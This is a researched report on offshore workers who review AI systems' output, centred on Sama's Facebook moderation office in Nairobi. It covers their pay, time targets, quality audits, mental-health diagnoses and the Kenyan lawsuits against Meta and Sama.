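# Offshore workers in the human oversight of AI: conditions, quality and accountability

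## Who reviews the work of AI systems

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person reviews, corrects or approves what an AI system does. Technology companies offer it as a safeguard against their systems' mistakes, and some European laws require it. The reviewer is often a contractor in Kenya, the Philippines or India. A business process outsourcing (BPO) firm employs the contractor and sells the work to the contracting company, which owns the AI system or the platform.

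The best-documented form of this work is content moderation, in which reviewers decide whether a post flagged by a user or by software breaks a platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described its process in some detail.

### One flagged post

When someone in Manila posts an insult in Tagalog on Facebook, a classifier, which is a model that sorts items into categories such as allowed and not allowed, checks the post against Facebook's rules. The classifier's decision is usually final, because Meta's software removes most of the rule-breaking posts it finds before any user reports them. Bullying is harder to classify because the same words can be an attack from a stranger or a joke between friends. If the classifier can't tell which, the post goes to a reviewer who knows the language and the subject, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

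Meta says its software ranks posts awaiting human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so a mild insult with twenty views waits behind a viral post about suicide. The language of a post determines which reviewers receive it. Meta gives the example of a Tagalog post reported at night in the Philippines, which goes to a Tagalog speaker who may be local or may work in another time zone. A reviewer anywhere can judge a nude photograph, because it needs no translation.

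The reviewer sees the post in a standard layout, beside a searchable copy of the rules and a tool that Meta says highlights slurs used in the region. The reviewer can leave the post up, take it down, or pass it to specialists on Meta's policy and operations teams. A reviewer who takes it down also marks which rule it broke. The author can appeal.

Reviewers see only the posts that software or users flag. If the classifier passes a harmful post and nobody reports it, even a skilled reviewer has no chance to catch it. Some reports never reach a reviewer either, because Meta's software acts by itself on those it can analyse.

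Those descriptions date from 2022 to 2024, and the human share has since shrunk. In March Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that by June large language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, 2026). For some types of content, the cut in human review could exceed 90%. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took the same story to mean a 90% cut across all content review, which is probably a misreading.

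Meta says that in its tests the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more violations. But some of its own staff told the Guardian that the tools miss nuance, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate posts, as the news site bdnews24 reports in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

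### Moderation, annotation and remote assistance

A moderator exercises oversight in the strict sense, because their judgement of an individual item changes what happens to it. Remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises an automated vehicle without steering it, also qualifies, because the advice bears on something the vehicle is about to do. This oversight is more limited, though, because the vehicle's own software continues to drive.

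Annotators label, rank or correct data that a company uses to train or test an AI system. For example, they draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs or rank chatbot answers by quality. No live decision depends on their work, and they cannot stop the system from acting. Annotation is therefore closer to teaching a system than to checking it, even if a company cites its annotators as proof that humans check its product.

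The labelling used to train classifiers still matters, because it determines what they flag and therefore what moderators see. Labels are also the standard for measuring errors. Meta can report 13% fewer mistakes only if someone has first decided which decisions were mistakes.

Moderating content and labelling training data overlap in practice. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, reviewers train the software each time they decide on a post. A careless decision can therefore mishandle the post and also make the next version of the classifier worse. Some workers also hold both jobs. Working with a moderators' union, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 workers for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. Of the 78 who called themselves moderators, 18 also labelled data.

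Some hidden work fits under none of these headings. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) mentions workers in Madagascar who watched video feeds from cameras that were supposedly powered by AI. These workers did the monitoring themselves and had no machine decision to review.

### From the contracting company to the worker

The shortest supply chains have three parties. Meta, for example, buys moderation from Accenture, which pays the moderators. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the suppliers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes longer chains, in which contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, so a worker with a complaint may have to pursue a firm with no office to visit.

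Gig platforms treat workers as independent contractors, not employees, and pay them by the task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Medellín, told AFP (2025) that she worked for five labelling platforms at once, earning between 5 and 25 US cents a task. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for Germany's state-owned development agency GIZ, ranks platform work as the most informal arrangement. Outsourcing firms provide a building, a supervisor and usually a contract, though a short one, but they do not always pay better. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports International Labour Organization surveys from 2022–23, which found that Indian platform workers earned $3.90 an hour and employees of Indian outsourcing firms earned $2.20.

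Clients pass instructions and performance targets down the chain, and often supply the software too. A worker at Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, told Arends that her team did everything on Meta's own tools. A Meta system ran alongside Sama's attendance software and logged productivity and bathroom breaks. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment. GIZ describes firms that measure average handling time, flag idle minutes and often demand accuracy of 98% or 99%. Workers who fall short lose bonuses or are dismissed.

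Contracts with suppliers also include some protections for workers, at least on paper. Meta's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) lists contract terms that require its partners to provide good facilities, wellness breaks and psychological support, and says that Meta staff visit the sites to check. Meta is therefore both the customer for the work and the inspector of how its suppliers treat their workers.

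Confidentiality agreements make outside checks difficult. Moderators and annotators are the people most likely to know how often human review fails, and many of them have agreed not to talk about it. In a survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of the 63 respondents to a question about problems at work cited strict confidentiality terms, and 52 cited fear of reprisal for speaking up. The sample leans heavily towards former employees of one firm, Sama, and the researchers do not present it as representative.

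In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, Silva found that some intermediaries drew between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Google accounted for roughly 30% of the labelling company Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, and Appen then cut its costs by $13.5 million. A supplier this dependent on one client is badly placed to tell it that a target is too fast for careful work.

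### How large the chain is

Nobody knows how many people do this work. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa, and platforms' remote workforces are even harder to count. In January 2022, Meta said its partners employed over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites, covering over 50 languages. That figure covers only one company and predates the switch to language models.

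Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work, including both outsourcing firms and gig platforms. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva compiled the list from press reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications, and calls it "likely incomplete". Amazon, Google and Meta had declined in 2025 to say which annotation services they used, so 30 is best read as a minimum. Silva also reports that almost 500 companies are active in AI data collection and labelling, a figure that comes from the business database Crunchbase and covers the whole market, not just suppliers to these five companies.

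For Africa, Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 firms and found operations in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, though only ten of the firms currently operate there. They began with companies where union members had worked and then read those companies' websites. This is a sensible way to study a secretive industry, but it will miss firms that no member knew. The evidence that the firms mainly serve North American and European clients is weaker, because client data existed for only seven of them.

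Dollar estimates of the market's size deserve less trust. Arends cites a forecast that the annotation market will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034. Silva cites reports that Google's $150 million of business was about a fifth of the income of Scale AI, a single labelling company. That would put Scale AI's income at around $750 million, well over half of the estimated 2024 market. The forecasters were probably measuring something narrower than the industry Silva describes.

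### Why companies outsource

Cost is the first reason given in nearly every account of why companies send this work offshore. Williams and Miceli compare contractors in the United States, who earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, with workers in Kenya who did similar tasks for the same client for less than $2 an hour. Outsourcing firms with offices on several continents also already have reviewers who work in dozens of languages and at all hours, which a platform with users everywhere needs. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, says in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, that the companies want labour that is both cheap and available around the clock.

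Companies also want to get this labour quickly and to stop paying for it quickly when a project ends. Amazon advertises an on-demand workforce of over 500,000 independent contractors through Mechanical Turk, its gig platform. Companies could not hire employees that fast or dismiss them as easily.

A more contentious explanation is that companies outsource to put legal distance between themselves and the workers. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) calls the structure "engineered to allow evasion of accountability". Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025) takes a similar view after interviews with more than 200 data workers and food delivery riders. There is evidence that companies use this distance once they have it. Silva notes that when workers took Google and Meta to court, both companies answered that the intermediary was responsible. It is harder to establish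 that companies outsource for this purpose. Interviews with workers can show how outsourcing affects them, but they are weak evidence of what managers in California intended, and wages, languages and night shifts would be reason enough to hire in Nairobi.

Outsourcing can separate a company from its workers in two ways. Any outsourcing contract puts another employer between them, as Meta's contract with Covalen does for staff in Dublin. A contract with a firm abroad also puts a border between them, which allows the company to dispute jurisdiction, meaning a court's legal power to hear a case against a particular party. Meta did this in Kenya. A wish to avoid being the employer would fit Meta's outsourcing in both Kenya and Dublin, but the Dublin contract would make little sense if the only purpose were to escape a country's labour law.

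### What offshore means

Offshore work is done in a different country from the contracting company, but the worker may still be close to the content. A moderator in Nairobi is offshore to Meta, yet may live a few streets from the person whose post they are reviewing, and will understand a Swahili insult better than almost anyone at Meta's headquarters. Meta applies the same reasoning when it hires, seeking Spanish speakers from Mexico rather than Spain to review posts from Mexico. For work that depends on this kind of local knowledge, moving review offshore should make it more accurate.

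Pidoux and colleagues point out that outsourcing firms in Africa mostly moderate for English-speaking markets, under guidelines written for those markets. The same office in Nairobi can understand the context of some posts better than any other office but be very unfamiliar with the context of others.

Outsourcing seems to cause bad conditions in richer countries too, and moving the work offshore seems to make them worse. The union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15, and found that the poor conditions known from the Global South were also widespread in the United States. Silva cites surveys by Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, in which gig workers in poorer countries fared substantially worse than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client.

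A promise that humans check an AI system means very little unless it is clear who does the checking, who employs them, what training they have and how much time they get for each item. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* mentions moderators with a quota of one task every 50 seconds. It should also be clear how often the reviewers are right, who decided what counts as right, and whether the worker, the outsourcing firm or the company whose system it is must answer for a wrong decision that hurts someone.

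## Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi

From 2019 until March 2023, Sama ran an office for Meta near a slum on the outskirts of Nairobi, where moderators reviewed flagged Facebook posts from across Sub-Saharan Africa. In his TIME investigation *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022), Perrigo reported that the centre had nearly 200 moderators in early 2022, who together spoke at least 11 African languages. About 260 people lost their jobs when it closed.

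Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and read payslips, contracts and internal emails. Moderators and managers later gave conflicting sworn accounts in a lawsuit. Both appear in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an interim ruling made before a trial could test either account.

### Recruitment and training

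Sama advertised across Africa for people who spoke particular languages and would move to Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a 27-year-old South African graduate looking for his first job, answered an advertisement for Zulu speakers in 2019. He told Perrigo that he had expected to remove false information from social media, and that nobody at the interview had mentioned disturbing content. Sama asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement after he arrived in Nairobi, and only then explained what he would be looking at. Two moderators from other countries said they had answered advertisements for call centre agents.

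Mahlet Yilma Lemma gave the court a similar account. She was living in Ethiopia when she applied to be an Amharic-speaking call centre agent, and was puzzled when the interviewer asked what she found offensive on social media. Her offer letter called the job "Content Moderator", but she says she had no idea what that meant. She flew to Nairobi four days after the date on the letter.

Sama (2022) denies hiring anyone under false pretences and says it trained recruiters to share sample content from the first interview onwards. Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, said in court that recruits saw samples during training, that wellness professionals assessed their resilience before they started, and that anyone could turn the job down. Sama also told Perrigo that it had made its induction more open about what to expect since 2019, which suggests that Motaung and Yilma got less warning than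 later recruits. Recruits who first see the material after moving to another country also find it harder to refuse, even though Sama says it paid for the journey home.

Accenture asks many of its Facebook moderators in the United States and Europe to sign a form acknowledging that they may develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Moderators at Sama said they signed nothing like it. Such a form protects the employer, but recruits who sign it at least learn of the risk.

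Recruits trained for three weeks on Facebook's policies and categories of violation, sat tests in the fourth week, and in most cases began live work a week later. They also practised on graphic posts without being scored. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated Amharic content, told the court that the training was rushed and that trainers did not allow notes. Sama answered that nobody had complained about this at the time.

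### Pay and hours

Moderators from abroad earned about 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($528) a month before tax, including a relocation bonus. Perrigo calculated that this came to $2.20 an hour after tax for a 45-hour week. Kenyans got no relocation bonus and took home about $1.46 an hour. Sama says it paid three times the Kenyan minimum wage and twice the living wage. The minimum-wage claim is compatible with Perrigo's figures, since a wage can be several times a low legal minimum and still be among the lowest for Facebook moderators anywhere. The living-wage claim is harder to reconcile with the accounts of moderators, who said their pay covered basic costs and left nothing to save.

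Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC in 2018 that paying substantially more would distort local labour markets. That argument is weaker for moderators whom Sama had to recruit from other countries for their languages. Perrigo reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (2022) that Sama announced pay rises of 30% to 50% two weeks after the TIME investigation, raising the lowest take-home pay to about $2.20 an hour.

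An earlier attempt to get a rise had failed. In July 2019 Motaung drafted a petition asking Sama to double everyone's pay and threatening a strike. Sama fired him the next month, saying that he had bullied colleagues into signing and had endangered its relationship with Facebook. Sama says there was never a strike. Facebook employees visited from Dublin every few months, but five moderators told Perrigo that Sama's managers regularly told staff not to discuss pay with the visitors. Meta's inspections would therefore have missed some complaints about pay.

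Sama and the moderators also disagree about hours. Sama says it capped the week at 37.4 hours and required an hour and a half of meal and wellness breaks a day. A 2019 contract that Perrigo read allowed 45 hours a week. The two figures are consistent if Sama's cap excludes breaks, because five nine-hour days with 90 minutes of breaks each leave 37.5 hours of work. But the moderators told the court that they got only an hour of breaks a day, and that the software counted trips to the bathroom as time away from work.

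### Fifty seconds an item

Moderators worked in a Meta program called SRT, which sent them one "ticket" after another, each containing a post to judge. A clock started when they opened a post. "Idris", a moderator using a pseudonym, told Perrigo that Sama wanted an average of 50 seconds per post and checked his average every week. Other employees said the target moved between 36 and 70 seconds, depending on workload and staffing. Yilma told the court that the limit was 60 seconds. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that "Wabe", an Ethiopian moderator, remembered a limit of 60 to 70 seconds.

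A moderator who averages 50 seconds a post and never pauses between posts can review 576 in eight hours. If Sama's figures for breaks are right, the working day was closer to seven and a half hours.

| Average time per item | Most items in 8 hours | Most items in 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 800 | 750 |
| 50 seconds | 576 | 540 |
| 60 seconds | 480 | 450 |
| 70 seconds | 411 | 385 |

Yilma said that she had to handle between 500 and 1,000 items a day. Alwala replied that this was impossible, since 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would take over 16 hours. The objection is fair for 1,000 items, which would require a decision every 29 seconds, but 500 is about what the target implies.

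The target was an average, so a moderator could spend three minutes on a difficult post after clearing a run of obvious spam. It also allowed more time than was normal in some other workplaces. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites research in which moderators often had only 10 to 30 seconds.

Facebook had publicly denied setting quotas in 2018, when Ellen Silver, one of its vice-presidents, wrote that reviewers did not have to evaluate any set number of posts. A Meta spokesperson told Perrigo that the company asks contractors to let moderators take as much time as they need. However, an average time per post combined with a fixed shift is in effect a daily quota.

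Sama did not answer Perrigo's questions about targets. In court it denied pressuring moderators to finish within 60 seconds, and said that it did not consider speed or volume when dismissing moderators for poor performance or putting them on improvement plans. But Perrigo read performance reviews that measured moderators against a target time. Idris said that team leaders reprimanded slow moderators and then took them off Facebook work for retraining. He believed he could eventually lose his job, but he did not describe anyone being dismissed for slowness. The documents show that Sama measured speed, but they do not show how severely it punished slowness.

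It is also unclear who set the pace. Sama says its own managers tracked the work. The moderators say Meta set the handling time and Sama only copied their results from Meta's software onto payslips, where the results affected their bonuses. Idris thought the pressure came from Sama's managers, who were worried about what Facebook would see.

Moderators could not watch long videos in full in 50 seconds, so Facebook's guidelines let them approve a video after the first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor Meta's software had flagged a particular moment. Yilma remembered a slightly different rule, which was to watch the first and last 15 seconds. Meta's spokesperson said the policy stopped moderators from wasting time on long videos that did not appear to break any rules.

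### How Sama audited decisions

Sama checked a sample of moderators' decisions by giving the same posts to a quality analyst, usually a former moderator who knew Facebook's policies well. If the analyst and the moderator disagreed, the analyst's decision stood and the moderator's quality score fell. They also had to agree on the reason for a removal, so a moderator who correctly took down a threat but filed it under the wrong rule could lose marks.

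Moderators had to score at least 84%. GIZ found outsourcing firms elsewhere demanding 98% or 99%, although many moderation decisions are harder than labelling tasks with a clear answer. Someone who reviewed 576 posts and scored exactly 84% would have made about 92 decisions that an analyst would mark wrong. In some of these, the analyst would disagree only with the reason given, not with whether the post should stay up. An audit could correct only the decisions in its sample, so any other mistake would stand unless a user appealed or reported the post again.

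The score measures agreement with the analyst, who can also be wrong. For example, if a moderator followed the 15-second rule and approved a video with a call to violence in its fortieth minute, an analyst following the same rule would agree. The video would stay up without lowering the moderator's score.

### Counselling

Sama told the court that it had qualified counsellors available at all hours and scheduled a session for every moderator every two weeks. Its health insurance covered mental illness, with limits of 1,000,000 shillings for hospital treatment and 50,000 for outpatient care. The moderators answered that the counsellors were not psychiatrists, that the outpatient limit was too low to pay for one, and that some of the counselling took place in groups with no privacy.

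A former counsellor supported part of their complaint, telling Perrigo that managers made the final decision on wellness breaks and repeatedly refused them because of productivity. Wabe gave Hellerstein an example from January 2022, when he opened a livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia and recognised people he had grown up with. He asked his supervisor for a five-minute break, and she refused. He left his desk anyway and spent 20 minutes crying outside.

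### The diagnoses of December 2024

By late 2024, 185 former moderators were suing Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed the 144 who volunteered, and the moderators' lawyers filed his reports with the court on 4 December. He classed 81% of them, about 117 people, as having severe PTSD, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024).

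Later accounts are less precise about the figures. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that more than 140 people had severe PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder, which would make everyone's PTSD severe. Foxglove, a London legal organisation that supports the case, said the work had traumatised 100% of those tested. The safest reading is that more than 140 people had PTSD or another mental illness, and roughly 117 of them had severe PTSD.

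The moderators had a financial interest in the result, and their own side commissioned the reports. Neither Stockwell nor The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* names the diagnostic test that Kanyanya used, so another psychiatrist could not repeat the assessment from these accounts.

People who felt ill were also more likely to volunteer, but this can explain only part of the result. Even if all 41 claimants who did not volunteer were healthy, the share who were ill would still be 117 out of 185, or 63%. If those 117 all belonged to the final workforce of about 260, and nobody else in it was ill, the share would be 45%. It could be lower only if some diagnoses were mistaken or if the pool also included everyone who had left since 2019.

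It is harder to say how much of the illness came from the job. Kanyanya had no comparison group, such as migrants of the same age who labelled images for Sama. Wabe had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia before he became a moderator. Other claimants were refugees from wars. All of the claimants had lost their jobs, and some had also lost their right to stay in Kenya. The resilience assessments that Sama says it carried out before people started work could provide a partial baseline.

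Some individual symptoms are more clearly linked to the work. One woman described a fear of dotted patterns that began after she saw maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand, and another moderator had nightmares about posts from the job. Kanyanya found many moderators in a precarious state about a year after they had stopped moderating. Working conditions other than the content also did harm. A psychiatrist who saw Yilma in 2021 linked her insomnia to irregular hours and recommended day shifts. Yilma says Sama made no substantial change. Sama says she asked for only one week of day shifts and got it.

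Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit. It told Stockwell that its contracts set expectations about counselling, training and pay, and that moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white. Sama did not respond. In 2023 it had told the court that any illness the moderators had was not caused by their jobs. But the judge noted that Sama had provided counsellors and offered a year of support after the job ended, and concluded that both sides accepted the work was hazardous. The Court of Appeal has since lifted the judge's interim orders, finding it unfair to have made them before hearing the companies' side (Muthoni, *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, 2024).

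### Moderators at other companies

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry. The moderators were mostly young men in Asia and were not involved in a lawsuit. The 80% response rate makes self-selection a much smaller problem than it was in Nairobi. Of the respondents, 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third had scores associated with clinical depression.

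Those rates are serious, but far below Kanyanya's. The figures are not directly comparable, because Spence and DeMarco used questionnaires about general distress and secondary trauma and did not diagnose PTSD. Their moderators also had an easier job. Only 29% saw content every day that they found distressing, whereas Gebrekidan told the court that most of what she reviewed each day included mutilated bodies, killings and people burning alive.

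Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. This looks more like a threshold than a steady increase, and suggests that rotating people off the worst material might help. But the moderators judged for themselves what was distressing, so people who were already unwell may have reported more of it.

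An earlier survey by Spence and colleagues, which recruited moderators anonymously online, found moderate to severe distress in 35% of participants. They were older, more often European and had been in the job longer, so self-selection alone does not explain the gap. Self-selection is still a reason to expect higher rates among volunteers than in a whole workforce.

The evidence on counselling is mixed. Moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. Most of the moderators Perrigo spoke to distrusted Sama's counsellors, so its counselling seems less protective than a list of its services would suggest. However, half of the people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved.

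### Speed, distress and accuracy

Tired, frightened and hurried moderators presumably make more mistakes, but the evidence for this from Nairobi is indirect. The clearest conflict is between the moderators' targets and blurring, which Meta presents as a protection. One moderator told Perrigo that he avoided blurring because he might misjudge what he could not see clearly, and a mistake would lower his score. Other moderators told the court that blurring also slowed them down. If they are right, the accuracy and speed targets discouraged moderators from using a tool meant to protect them.

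*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan with working moderators. After two weeks with ordinary images, 76 moderators switched to black and white for two weeks and 37 switched to blurred images. Black and white increased positive feelings, while blurring reduced them and frustrated the moderators. The trial found no change in negative feelings in either group, though the groups were probably too small to detect a modest effect. Black and white is therefore the more promising option, provided moderators can still distinguish things like blood and mud without colour.

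That trial measured mood. Lewitzka and colleagues also designed their own experiment to study harm. Its 309 online participants judged images in colour, in black and white or blurred. The researchers chose images that people could judge about equally well in each format, and excluded participants who misjudged clear cases. These choices make sense for a study of distress, but they remove many of the mistakes that researchers would need to count in a study of accuracy.

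Having to work quickly could cause mistakes even when a moderator feels well. Perrigo gives the example of a two-hour video in Amharic that called people traitors if they were married to members of two other ethnic groups. A rights group said it had reported the video, which then stayed up for at least three months. Perrigo suggests that the 15-second rule might explain such cases, but the report may instead have waited in a queue or never reached a moderator.

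Bad conditions can also reduce accuracy by driving out the people who understand a language. Six Ethiopian moderators resigned in one week in January 2022, during Ethiopia's civil war. Sama reports annual staff turnover of 4%, but that figure covers the whole company, and moderation made up less than 4% of its business. A replacement could learn Facebook's rules in a month but would take longer to learn which insults had become calls to violence.

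Gebrekidan said that she became desensitised to graphic content over time. This might have helped her to decide calmly, or it might have made her underestimate how shocking a post was.

Meta and Sama were well placed to test whether fatigue and time pressure reduced moderators' accuracy. The software recorded how long each decision took, and the audits recorded whether an analyst agreed with it. Comparing a moderator's scores early and late in a shift would give some idea of the effect of fatigue. The target time varied between 36 and 70 seconds, so the companies could also have checked whether accuracy fell when the target was shortened, allowing for changes in the kind of posts. The closest evidence is anecdotal. Some moderators thought Sama reopened the office in late 2021 because managers expected speed and quality to improve there, and several said the opposite happened.

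### After Sama

Meta moved the Nairobi contract to Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm that already had an office in the city and more than 22,000 employees in Africa. Majorel told the court that it had hired new moderators from East and Southern Africa, brought them to Kenya and begun training them. It gave evidence about the cost of the delay and its right to choose its own staff, but no handling times or quality scores to compare with Sama's.

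Meta's later moderators also include people in Ghana. *Wellbeing in Crisis*, a University of Edinburgh policy report by Heyworth, cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation into their treatment. The investigation's headline refers to suicide attempts and sackings and calls their conditions the worst yet. These allegations are serious enough to cast doubt on the idea that the problems ended with Sama's contract. Showing that conditions are worse in Ghana than in Nairobi would require more evidence, starting with what the moderators earn, how long they get for each post and how many of them are ill.

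## The moderators' lawsuits against Meta in Kenya

Former Facebook moderators have been suing Meta and Sama in Kenya since May 2022, but no court appears to have decided whether either company broke the law. The rulings so far deal with preliminary matters, mainly whether a Kenyan court can hear a case against Meta.

The two main cases are both in the Employment and Labour Relations Court, which handles workplace disputes. Daniel Motaung brought one nearly three years after Sama fired him. About 185 moderators who lost their jobs when the Nairobi centre closed brought the other, known as *Arendse* after its first claimant, Kiana Monique Arendse. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) gives a useful overview but uses the name *Arendse* for a third lawsuit, about hate speech on Facebook, which is correctly called *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025).

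### Motaung's petition

Motaung sued Sama and two Meta companies, the American parent and its Irish subsidiary, on behalf of himself and other moderators. According to Nothias, Motaung accused them of human trafficking, irregular pay and union-busting, among other things. Sama replied that it had dismissed him lawfully, that a foreigner living outside Kenya had no right to bring the case, and that he could not claim on behalf of people he did not name.

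Meta did not answer the accusations. On 30 May 2022 it asked the court to remove it from the case, and it had serious grounds. Motaung's contract was with Sama, a Kenyan company that accepted full responsibility as his employer. The law treats companies as separate, so a customer does not normally owe anything to its supplier's staff. Meta also argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply to foreign companies with no presence in the country. Even if Meta was right, Motaung could still pursue his case against Sama in Kenya, under a contract governed by Kenyan law.

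Meta also objected that Motaung had not served it properly. Before a Kenyan court can exercise power over a defendant abroad, the claimant must get the court's permission to deliver the papers there, a step called service out of the jurisdiction. This lets a judge check that there is a good reason to make a foreigner defend a case in Kenya. Motaung had not asked for permission. He thought he didn't need it, because Meta earned advertising revenue in Kenya and a Nairobi law firm had confirmed that it represented Meta and then accepted the papers. That firm passed the papers to another, which raised the objection.

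Justice Jacob Gakeri agreed with much of this in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Ruling Petition No. E071 of 2022* (2023). He held that Motaung had to prove that Meta did business in Kenya, and that documents printed from the internet were not enough. He also held that the law firm's acceptance of the papers did not replace the court's permission. He was therefore "not satisfied" that the court had assumed jurisdiction over Meta. But he refused to remove Meta from the case, because whether it had also been Motaung's employer depended on evidence the court had not yet heard, and he gave Motaung a chance to ask for permission.

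Judge Gakeri kept Meta in the case out of fairness to Motaung. Nothias writes that Meta's extensive operations in Kenya helped to convince the judge, but Gakeri found that Motaung had not proved that Meta had such operations.

Meta appealed, with a reasonable argument. Kenyan precedent has long required a court without jurisdiction to stop at once, yet Gakeri had said that he had not assumed jurisdiction over Meta and then given directions for the case to continue. In July 2023 the Court of Appeal, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023), accepted that Meta could argue this point on appeal but refused to halt the case in the meantime. The judges said the employment court clearly had the power to hear this type of dispute, while Meta's objection that it was a foreign company depended on evidence that a trial would have to test.

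Motaung applied for permission on 6 February 2023, the day of Gakeri's ruling. Nothias reports that Motaung did not get it until January 2024, after a long argument over technicalities such as notarisation. This was 20 months after he filed his petition. He then served Meta by courier and email.

### The dismissed moderators' petition

Sama called its moderators to a meeting on 10 January 2023 and told them they would lose their jobs. The moderators say a Sama programme director told them that Meta did not want to renew its contract. In its written notice, Sama said instead that it had decided to concentrate on labelling images. In March, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and most of the others joined them within a month.

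The moderators argued that the redundancies were a sham and a punishment for Motaung's lawsuit. They said that the work still existed and that Meta had given it to Majorel on condition that Majorel did not hire anyone from Sama. They wanted their jobs back, compensation, and lifelong treatment for any mental illness the work had caused.

Their lawyers avoided Motaung's problem by asking at the start for permission to serve Meta abroad. Justice Mathews Nduma granted it on 20 March 2023, the day they filed the petition, and allowed service by courier and email. Suing a foreign company in Kenya therefore does not necessarily involve a wait like Motaung's 20 months.

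Meta again asked the court to drop it from the case. In *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), Nduma refused. Meta had raised a preliminary objection, which can succeed only if it would defeat the claim even if everything the other side alleges is true. The moderators alleged that Meta had controlled their work in Nairobi and violated their rights there. If so, the court would be applying Kenyan law to events in Kenya. Nduma added that a company can violate the rights of people under its control without having a contract with them. He left the question of whether Meta was the moderators' employer to be decided at trial.

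### The "true employer" finding

Six weeks later Justice Byram Ongaya, who was handling the moderators' request for temporary protection while Nduma was on leave, answered that question provisionally. He found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was Meta's agent. Motaung had already called Meta his "true employer" in court, and the phrase spread after headlines such as NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators*.

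Ongaya relied on an English precedent in which employment consists of a duty to provide paid work, a duty to do it, and control over how it is done. He decided that Meta provided the work, because it owned the posts and the moderators could judge them only in SRT, Meta's program. In his view Meta also exercised control, because it wrote the rules, set the targets and monitored performance through SRT. Sama recruited and trained people and gave them an office, which he compared to the work of a human resources department. Kenyan law also counts an employer's agent as an employer, so Sama kept its own obligations.

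Using a client's software cannot be enough to make the client an employer, since call centre staff may work all day in a bank's computer system, under the bank's rules, while another company employs them. Ongaya accepted that Meta was entitled to outsource moderation. He also cited a 2022 case in which his court had found that an outsourcing firm was the sole employer of workers at Bolloré Africa Logistics. The court had seen the outsourcing contract in that case. Nobody produced one for Meta and Sama, and Sama said it worked for an unnamed contractor of Meta, not for Meta directly. Ongaya held Meta responsible for the employer's duties because he had seen no contract that assigned them to someone else.

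The finding therefore depended partly on the software and partly on Meta not having produced a contract with Sama. If Meta produces one at trial that makes Sama responsible for pay, safety and dismissals, a judge might reach a different conclusion. The moderators could reply that what happened in the office matters more than the contract. The moderators' own paperwork does not settle who employed them. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan's 2021 job offer did not identify her employer, but a Sama director signed the extension of her contract a year later.

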